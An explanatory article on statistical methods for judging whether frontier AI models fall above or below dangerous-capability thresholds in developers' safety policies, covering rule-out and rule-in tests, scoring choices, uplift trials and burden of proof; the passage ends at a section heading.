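# Statistical tests for deciding whether an AI model is above or below a safety threshold

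## Safety thresholds and the tests that compare a model with them

Statistical tests for AI safety thresholds are procedures for deciding, from a limited number of trials, whether an AI model is below or above a level of dangerous ability. The companies that build the most capable models (frontier models) have written policies that tie safeguards to such levels. For instance, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon needs stronger filters on its answers and tighter security around its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). Testers can't observe a model's ability directly, so they give the model tasks and count how often it succeeds. The count varies a little each time they repeat the test. Someone then has to judge whether the count is good evidence that the model is below the level, good evidence that it is above, or neither.

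### Capability thresholds in current policies

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, and the developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of a model, to check whether it has reached them.

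Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds. One covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic plans to protect these models at least as strongly as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) measures do, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and controls against theft of the weights. Another threshold covers automated research. Anthropic will count it as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. In that case, its plans include logging and analysing all critical development work and publishing risk reports that outsiders review.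 The first version of the policy was stricter in form. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed itself to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 gave. OpenAI must then have working safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack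 on such systems from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to meet this cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which it judged sufficient for release by the time of the announcement.

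Google DeepMind bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company defines these levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind must determine that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model externally. A safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, informs that determination. Version 3.1 also adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

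The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and each developer that follows it has its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of one such framework. The "systemic" risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers, and the second tier for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as the High threshold. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

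### Evaluation thresholds

Test scores cannot be compared directly with phrases such as "significantly help" and "meaningful help". Developers therefore choose an evaluation threshold, which is a score on a particular test that stands in for the capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has one for most of its evaluations. For a set of virology questions with images, it is 22.1%, the average score of human experts. OpenAI calls its version "indicative thresholds". Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and may base them on expert assessments as well as scores.

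Developers choose evaluation thresholds and can revise them. In one trial for Opus 4.6, biologists with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more capable model. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing ability, but lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the revision didn't change that model's result. A group that averaged 3 would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

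A statistical test compares a model with the evaluation threshold. Increasing the sample size does not establish whether that threshold is a fair stand-in for the capability threshold, which depends on facts about biology, hacking, or how research is done. Anthropic states in the current version of its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

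### Rule-out and rule-in tests

The Opus 4.6 system card divides evaluations into two groups. Anthropic designs rule-out evaluations to establish that a model falls below a capability threshold. If the model misses certain performance targets, the company can conclude that it lacks the ability. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are of this type. Rule-in evaluations test whether a model has crossed the threshold, so they have a higher bar and require consistent, reliable success on tasks that would indicate a dangerous ability. Even when a model meets that bar, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the determination based on all the evidence, not the score alone.

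Anthropic writes that crossing the line on a rule-out test "does not automatically imply a rule-in". The test can no longer rule the ability out, but the model may still lack it, because a typical rule-out test consists of tasks that are necessary for the dangerous activity but far from sufficient. For example, a model that cannot analyse a viral genome cannot help much with engineering a virus, but one that can may still be useless at the later steps. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to cross the rule-out lines on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tasks. Anthropic still judged, mainly from trials with human participants and from expert probing, that it was below the next weapons capability threshold. In its governance framework, OpenAI also distinguishes between failing to rule an ability out and showing that a model has it.

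A single test can have both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 level of ability, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and Anthropic requires more evaluation for a score in between. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. The first score is one percentage point below the rule-in threshold, and whether this gap matters depends on how much the score would change if the testers ran everything again.

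### One result against a limit of 50%

Suppose a developer sets an evaluation threshold of 50% on some dangerous task and wants to know whether a model's true success rate is at least that high. The true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model made an unlimited number of them under the same conditions. The model succeeds in 40 of 100 independent attempts, so its observed success rate is 40%, which is only an estimate of the true rate.

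A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. For a rule-out test, the natural null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning its true success rate is 50% or more. The tester then calculates how often a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score as low as this one, with 40 or fewer successes. This probability, called the p-value, is 2.8%, the same as the chance of getting 40 or fewer heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of so low a count if the model were exactly at the limit, not the probability that the model is dangerous. For any model above the limit, so low a count would be even less likely.

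Before looking at the data, the tester chooses how small the p-value must be to reject the null hypothesis. With the conventional 5% cutoff, a model passes if it has 41 or fewer successes, because a fair coin gives 41 or fewer heads 4.4% of the time and 42 or fewer 6.7% of the time. A model with 40 successes therefore passes, and the tester concludes that it is below the evaluation threshold.

A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means declaring a model below the threshold when it is at or above it (a false clearance). A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, as when a model whose true rate is below 50% scores 45 by chance and the test does not clear it. If the developer then declares the model to be at or above the threshold, that is a false alarm. The power of the test is the probability that it avoids a type II error, and it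 rises as the model's true rate falls further below the threshold. A model whose true rate is 30% will almost always pass, but one whose true rate is 45% will fail three times out of four, because 100 attempts are too few to distinguish 45% from 50% reliably.

Simply observing that 40 is less than 50 also amounts to a decision rule (clear the model if it scores 49 or fewer), but that rule doesn't control the chance of error. The table gives the chance that each rule clears a model, for several true success rates.

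| True success rate | Clear if the score is under 50% | Clear if the test rejects (41 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99% | 99% |
| 40% | 97% | 62% |
| 45% | 82% | 24% |
| 50% | 46% | 4% |
| 55% | 13% | under 1% |

The bare comparison clears a model exactly at the limit 46% of the time. It still clears a model with a true rate of 55%, which is clearly over the limit, about one time in eight. The test reduces these figures to 4% and less than 1%, but it also fails to clear many models that are below the limit, as the upper rows show. More attempts would reduce these failures.

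The score alone also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. Four successes in 10 attempts, 40 in 100 and 400 in 1,000 are all 40%. A model whose true success rate is at the limit has a 38% chance of scoring 40% or lower in 10 attempts, but would essentially never score that low in 1,000. The standard error is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For an observed success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 40 in 100 that is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. For 4 in 10 it is 15.5 points, and for 400 in 1,000 about 1.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

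Testers use the standard error to calculate a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the observed rate to two above it, here from 30.4% to 49.6%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is an approximation, which can matter close to a limit. An exact calculation gives 30.3% to 50.3%, which includes the limit even though the test cleared the model. These results are consistent because a 95% interval allows 2.5% error at each end, the rule-out test allows 5% at one end only, and the p-value of 2.8% falls between the two. The 90% interval matches the test, and its upper end is 48.7%, below the limit.

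### Three verdicts

A rule-in test at the same limit reverses the null hypothesis. It starts from the claim that the true rate is 50% or less and rejects it only if the model succeeds so often that a model at 50% would rarely match it. Because success and failure are equally likely at 50%, the cutoff mirrors the one for the first test, at 59 or more successes in 100 attempts. Together, the two tests place the model below the evaluation threshold if it has 41 or fewer successes, above it if it has 59 or more, and leave the verdict undecided from 42 to 58. An undecided score, such as 45 or 55, does not show that the model is either dangerous or safe, because failing to prove one claim does not prove the other.

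OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows three similar outcomes. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. To find that a model has not crossed a threshold, OpenAI requires only that the automated evaluations did not cross their indicative thresholds, and it does not specify an error rate. Developers also need a rule for what to do when the result is undecided. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

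In the 50% example, most of the hard decisions had already been made. With a real model, the evaluator must first turn the policy's words into a quantity that a test can measure, then decide which claim needs proof and how much error to tolerate, all before any results arrive. The form of the test depends on whether the model is compared with a fixed limit, as in the example, or with a reference such as an earlier model. A comparison with a reference also needs a margin, which is the largest tolerable difference from the reference. The evaluator then sets the number of attempts, decides whether testing may stop early, and corrects for tasks that resemble one another or for many tests run side by side. Some errors, such as those from weak prompting, do not shrink with more attempts and need a separate allowance. The last decision is how to treat an undecided result, but the evaluator should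 write down this rule before testing begins, when nobody yet knows whom it will disadvantage.

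## Turning a policy threshold into a quantity that can be measured

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. No test directly measures whether a model can replace such an expert. An evaluator has to choose tasks, conditions and a scoring rule that produce a number, and different reasonable choices can put the same model above or below the same threshold.

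### From the threat to the task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision the result will inform. The designer then describes who might do harm and how, identifies the abilities that would make a critical difference to that person, and sets the level at which those abilities become dangerous. In the paper's running example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, who can already program and know the site, so there is little point in testing whether the model can teach programming or research the target from outside. Insiders may not know how to move from one computer to another inside the network, so the test should measure whether the model can do this. One possible threshold is doing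 it with a high probability of evading standard security software.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, strongly tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. The network example is strongly tied to the threat, but experts could still disagree about a result because "high probability" and "standard security software" could each mean several things. A usable version would name the software, describe the network and state the probability as a number.

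The type of assessment also determines which quantity is measured. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes three common approaches. Developers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with an earlier model's, which gives a difference in scores. They can test an ability that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, which gives a success rate. Or they can have one group of people simulate a large part of an attack with the model's help and another group do so without it, which gives a difference between the groups' results.

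### Model version, elicitation, tasks and scoring

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called snapshots. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several, including "helpful-only" snapshots without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on weapons tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work. For each automated biology test, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. Together, these scores may be better than any single snapshot could achieve. Trials with human participants take too long to repeat for every snapshot, so Anthropic ran them on one earlier helpful-only version. It used the automated scores to argue that this version was about as capable as the released model.

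A success rate also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computation that testers give the model. Weak elicitation makes the rate too low. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 search and biology tools, let it reason at length on most tests, and rewrote the prompts after studying failures.

Measuring a model against a threshold requires a separate rule for how to count refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. If a model refuses 90% of requests to do a dangerous task and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, it will complete the task for 8% of requests. The 8% describes how the released model behaves, but the 80% is the figure to compare with a capability threshold, because someone who steals the weights may be able to train the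 refusals away.

The choice of tasks limits what a score can show. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a security flaw in code. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember it. If the flaw is newer but public, the model can look it up online. Cutting off the internet prevents that, but real attackers have internet access. The biochemist Batalis makes a similar point about biology tests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). A model that spots errors testers inserted into published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

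Scoring rules can change a result as much as the tasks do. Each question in the VCT, a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains several true-or-false statements. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. If each question had five statements and a model judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get only 59% of the questions right (0.9⁵). Another SecureBio test requires a model to design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and also pass DNA suppliers' screening. Every model Anthropic tested could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. Separate scores for assembly and evasion would have made the models look more dangerous than a score for the combined task.

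### Average success, success in k attempts and the best of k

Testers usually run a model on each task several times. They can report the average success rate, which is the share of runs that succeed, or success in *k* attempts, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one success in ten runs. This model is far below a 50% limit if the limit applies to the average success rate, but above it if the limit applies to success in ten attempts. To stay under 50% on success in ten attempts, a model would need a success rate below 6.7% per run.

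Testers have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because applying it to the average success rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose two models each average 10% over ten tasks. One succeeds 10% of the time on every task, so it will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. The other always solves one task and never solves the rest, so it will still have solved only 10% of them after ten attempts.

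Small errors in the estimated success rate per run become large errors in the estimated chance of at least one success in ten runs. Ten successes in 100 runs of one task give an exact 95% interval of about 5% to 18% for the success rate per run. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives a range of roughly 40% to 86% for the chance over ten runs.

Inserting the observed rate into the formula also gives an answer that is too low on average. With 20 runs per task and a true rate of 10%, the estimates of success in ten attempts would average 57% instead of 65%, which makes the model look safer than it is. A better method is to calculate the share of all possible sets of ten runs out of the 20 that contain at least one success. If two of the 20 runs succeeded, that share is 76%.

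Many tests give a score on a scale instead of a pass or fail, and testers sometimes report the best score out of *k* runs. The best score rises with *k* even though the model stays the same. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A model with a true mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08 would have an average best-of-five score of about 0.79. The table shows how the mean and the best score change with the number of runs.

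| Runs (*k*) | Chance of at least one success, at 10% per run | Average best score, for a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.85 |

### Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation

Anthropic uses a best-of-five score in its long-form virology evaluation, which it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model works as an agent with tools and has to design the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a dangerous virus. It succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately. There are two tasks, one on influenza and one on SARS-CoV. Anthropic compares the score with its rule-out limit of 50% and its rule-in limit of 80%, and calls the range between them a middle zone.

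Anthropic reports these "max of 5" scores:

| Model | Influenza task | SARS-CoV task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Anthropic described the 0.79 as "at" the rule-in threshold, although the written rule puts it in the middle zone. The difference had no practical effect because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections anyway.

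The model in the previous calculation has a true mean of only 0.70, but its best score in five runs would also be 0.79 on average. A single run would reach 0.80 about 11% of the time, and the best of five would do so 43% of the time. At the lower limit, a model with a true mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation would have a five-run average below 0.50 in 92% of tests, but its best of five would be below 0.50 in only 21%. Taking the maximum therefore makes false clearances rarer and false alarms more common than taking the average.

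Whether the maximum is the right target depends on how easily a user can tell which of several attempts is best. A hacker who runs five attacks quickly finds out which one worked, so the best attempt matters most. A novice with five virus protocols can't easily tell which is best, and testing each one in a laboratory would take time and materials. The virology evaluation picks out the best run using a scoring scheme that the novice would not have, so the average is closer to the real danger for that user. The maximum still makes sense in a rule-out test, where a developer wants to be confident that even the model's best work falls short of the threshold. It suits a rule-in test less well, because one good run in five doesn't show the consistent success that such a test requires.

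The usual standard error does not apply to a maximum. In the example, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.036, while the best of five has a standard deviation of 0.054 across sets of five. If two models' best scores each vary this much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.076, so chance could easily explain why Opus 4.6 scored 0.055 below Opus 4.5 on the influenza task. Extra runs make an average more accurate, but they raise the expected maximum. Reporting the highest score across snapshots raises it further. With four equally able snapshots and five runs of each, the reported score would be the best of 20, which averages 0.85 in this example.

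Testers can avoid this difficulty by counting the runs that reach the limit. If a share *q* of runs score 0.80 or more, the chance that the best of five does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. To show that this chance is below 50%, a tester has to show that *q* is below 12.9%. A standard test for a success rate can do this, but it requires the scores of all the runs and usually many more than five runs.

### Fixed limits, expert scores and control groups

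Fixed limits, such as the 50% and 80% in the virology evaluation, have no sampling error of their own. They are easy to apply, but someone has to justify the numbers. Gekker and colleagues suggest basing a limit either on the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable or on a baseline, such as what attackers can already do.

Anthropic's 22.1% limit for the VCT is the average score that SecureBio reported for human experts. It is an estimate, since a different group of experts would have scored a little higher or lower. Suppose SecureBio had tested 30 experts and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The average would have a standard error of 12/√30, or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for the true expert average would run from about 18% to 26%. If the model's score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.5²),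 or 3.3 points. A rule-out test at the 5% level would require the model to score 5.5 points below the experts, at 16.6% or less. A tester who treated 22.1% as exact would clear a model at 18.0%. The uncertainty in the limit doesn't change the result for Opus 4.6, which scored 48.3%, but it could for a weaker model.

An expert baseline also requires the experts and the model to answer the same questions. In a preliminary trial that used only some of the questions from a "creative biology" evaluation, biologists with doctorates scored 14%. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on the evaluation. If the biologists' questions were harder than the rest, that explains part of the gap. Anthropic considers it unclear where to set a passing score on this test and does not rely on it as strong evidence for a rule-out.

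The third option is a control group. In one uplift trial, Anthropic divided 20 PhD molecular biologists into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Anthropic had decided in advance that the threshold would be crossed only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. The requirement for full success is useful because a ratio can be large even when both scores are low, as when a rise from 2% to 4% counts as a doubling.

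Control groups help most when conditions change between trials. In Anthropic's virus-protocol trials, participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Their protocols averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 critical failures, respectively. Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the extra days using these averages alone. The control group in the Opus 4.6 trial had the same three days as the assisted group, so comparing those two groups avoids this problem. But Anthropic's limit of 1.8 critical failures applies only to the assisted group, so giving participants another day could bring a model closer to the limit even if the model stayed the same.

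A control group can also differ from the policy's baseline. Anthropic measured uplift for its ASL-3 weapons threshold against the tools available in 2023, but a control group in 2026 uses the internet of 2026. If that internet is more helpful than the 2023 tools, the trial will understate the uplift that the policy describes.

An earlier model can also serve as the reference. In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 could not yet help create novel weapons at the level of the company's higher threshold. It argued in part that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses.

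### The written protocol

Anthropic writes in its November 2026 advice that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Gekker and colleagues insist that experts should agree on thresholds during the design phase, because disputes during the final assessment do far more damage. The same reasoning applies to every other choice that could change the result. *Declare and Justify* (2024) goes further and argues that developers should state and justify the key assumptions behind their evaluations in any safety plan or regulatory process. One such assumption might be that a novice cannot pick out the best of five protocols.

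Before the runs that count, a protocol should set down:

- the decision that the result will inform, and the capability threshold that the test stands in for;
- the snapshots to test, and whether the verdict uses the released model or the highest score from any snapshot;
- the tools, prompts, time and computation for each run, and the date after which nobody may change them;
- the tasks, or the rule for sampling them, with a check for tasks that appeared in the training data;
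- the scoring scheme, including partial credit, and who applies it;
- the number of runs per task, and whether the summary is an average, success in *k* attempts or the best of *k*, with the value of *k*;
- the limit, where it comes from and how much error it carries;
- the statistical test, its error rates and the action to take if the result is undecided;
- the treatment of refusals, crashes and runs that reach the time limit.

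Before freezing the prompts, testers can study failures on a separate set of practice tasks and rewrite the prompts accordingly. They then use the final version for the runs that count toward the result.

The rule for handling refusals and crashes can decide the verdict. In the earlier example, the model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts against a limit of 50%. Suppose ten of the other 60 attempts ended in a refusal. If the testers count the refusals as failures, the p-value is still 2.8% and the model passes the rule-out test. If they exclude the refusals, the model has 40 successes in 90 attempts, the p-value rises to about 17%, and the model does not pass.

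## Choosing which claim must be proved and how much error to allow

A test protocol also needs a default conclusion for when the results are weak. In a rule-out test, the default is that the model is at or above the safety threshold, while in a rule-in test it is that the model is below. With only a few attempts, the choice between these tests often determines the conclusion.

### One score under two presumptions

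The same score can lead one evaluator to clear a model and another not to, depending on which claim each presumes to be true. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts and the limit is 50%. A model at exactly 50% would have 9 or fewer successes 41% of the time, far more than the usual 5% cutoff, so an evaluator who presumes that the model is at or above the limit keeps that presumption and does not clear it. An evaluator who presumes that the model is below the limit does clear it, because a model at exactly 50% would have 9 or more successes 75% of the time, which is also too often to reject the presumption.

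In 20 attempts, 5 or fewer successes overturn the first presumption, and 15 or more overturn the second. With 6 to 14 successes, each evaluator keeps their original presumption. The table shows each evaluator's chance of clearing a model with 20 attempts and with 100.

| True success rate | Presumed at or above, 20 attempts | Presumed at or above, 100 attempts | Presumed below, 20 attempts | Presumed below, 100 attempts |
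|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40% | 13% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 98% | 96% |
| 60% | under 1% | under 1% | 87% | 38% |
| 70% | under 1% | under 1% | 58% | under 1% |

Small studies favour the claim that is presumed true. A model with a true rate of 70% is well over the limit, but an evaluator who presumes it safe and makes only 20 attempts will clear it more often than not. With four attempts, even four successes give a p-value of 6.25%, which is too high to reject the presumption, so a developer that presumes its model safe and stops at four attempts cannot find it unsafe.

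### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

The second evaluator would be wrong to report the 9 in 20 as evidence that the model is safe. *Statistical significance and its critics* calls this a well-known fallacy, because a test may have little chance of producing a significant result even when a meaningful effect exists. The mistake is also common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 63% of 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts presented them as evidence of no effect.

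The same question arises in uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

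The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from the models cutting novices' success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. If the models had truly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. Detecting a doubling 95% of the time would take more than 400 people in each group.

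The trial does give evidence against very large effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and the trial's interval excludes an increase that large but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is fair if "substantially" means threefold or more. They also acknowledge the trial's low power. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

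Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large effect on different tasks. Novices answered biology problems on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology task, where the paper calls the groups with and without model access "statistically similar". Without an interval, that phrase means only that the test found no clear difference.

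Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which treats the effect as too large until the data show otherwise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply the same approach to tests of a model's own success rate. They report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

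### The burden of proof for generic drugs and radioactive sites

To sell a generic copy of a drug, a company has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. For years, the standard practice was to assume that the two drugs were the same and test for a difference. If the test found no significant difference, and its estimated power to detect an unacceptable difference was at least 80%, the analyst concluded that the drugs were equivalent.

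Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this method can fail a study for being more precise. In one example, experts accept a difference of up to 20 units in either direction. A study that measures a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passes, because the difference could be zero. A study that measures the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails, because the difference is clearly not zero, even though it is also clearly less than 20. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), favoured a method that presumes the drugs are not equivalent. Under that method, the first study fails and the second passes.

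The FDA recommended Schuirmann's preferred method in 1992, according to its later *Guidance for Industry*. A company whose study fails has not yet shown that its drug is equivalent to the original. The failure doesn't prove that the two drugs differ, and a further study might still show equivalence.

US agencies face a similar decision when they release land or buildings that once held radioactive material. The *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), written by the Environmental Protection Agency and three other federal agencies, lets planners presume either that an area exceeds the release limit (Scenario A) or that it meets the limit (Scenario B). Under the manual, they should decide which error would do more harm and presume the condition in which that error can occur. Releasing a contaminated area is usually worse than cleaning a safe one, so planners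 usually presume contamination, which the manual describes as "guilty until proven innocent".

Scenario B is for when the release criterion is no added radioactivity. No survey can prove that contamination is below zero, so no area could pass under Scenario A. Under Scenario B, planners choose a level above zero that the survey must be able to detect. The EPA Science Advisory Board supported including this option in the manual. An AI policy that forbade any uplift would create the same problem, because no trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so a rule-out test needs a limit that a safe model can fall measurably below.

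The presumption also determines who benefits from a good test. Under Scenario A, clean areas can fail because of a weak survey, so the site's operator has a reason to survey well. A weak survey under Scenario B can lead to the release of contaminated areas, so EPA tells regulators to watch the design closely and requires a check afterwards that the survey had enough power. AI developers run many of their own evaluations, and they benefit from weak tests if they presume that their models are safe.

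### Deriving a cut-off from costs

Instead of using the conventional 5% level, an evaluator can work out a cut-off from the costs of the two errors. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is at or above the threshold. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *P* × C(false clearance), and treating it as above has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C(false alarm). Treating the model as above is therefore cheaper when

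*P* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(false clearance)].

If a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false clearance is 100 times as bad, it is about 1%.

A 5% cut-off and a 5% significance level limit different things. The significance level caps how often the test clears a model that is exactly at the limit, however common such models are. Suppose nine in ten of the models that reach a tester have a true rate of 50%, which is exactly at the limit, and the rest have a true rate of 40%. With 100 attempts, the rule-out test clears 4.4% of the first group and 62% of the second. Because the first group is so much larger, 39% of the models that pass are at the limit.

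The cost rule uses the probability that this model is above the threshold. Calculating it requires a prior, which is a judgment made before the test of how likely the model is to be above. The next table gives the probability after the test for four priors and two results, assuming that all success rates within each side of the 50% limit were equally likely beforehand.

| Prior probability that the model is at or above the limit | After 9 successes in 20 | After 40 successes in 100 |
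|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 67% | 8.6% |

If a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, 40 successes in 100 are enough to clear the model under the first three priors but not the last. The p-value is 2.8% in every row because it does not depend on the prior. The score of 9 in 20 clears the model only for an evaluator who was already almost sure it was below the limit. In small studies, a prior can therefore act as a presumption that the model is above or below the limit, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about which prior to use. They could base it on the results of earlier models, agree on it before testing, and report whether the verdict changes under other reasonable priors.

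In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same rule to calculate how many trials an evaluator needs. Suppose an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify deployment, a result with no harmful outputs must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model produces harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, the evaluator needs 915 trials. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the evaluator needs 92,097.

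An evaluator with no defensible prior can still consider the consequences of errors when choosing a significance level. EPA notes that radiation risk is modelled as rising in proportion to dose, so an area just over the limit is only slightly more dangerous than one just under it. The manual therefore allows a higher error rate at the limit, provided that the survey rarely releases areas that are well over it. If danger rises sharply at the limit, the error rate there should be low. Danger is unlikely to jump suddenly when a model's success rate on a set of tasks reaches 50%, so an evaluator should also look at how often the test clears models at 60% or 70%. The simple cost formula assigns the same cost to every false clearance, however far the model is over the threshold.

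### Arguments for and against putting the burden on developers

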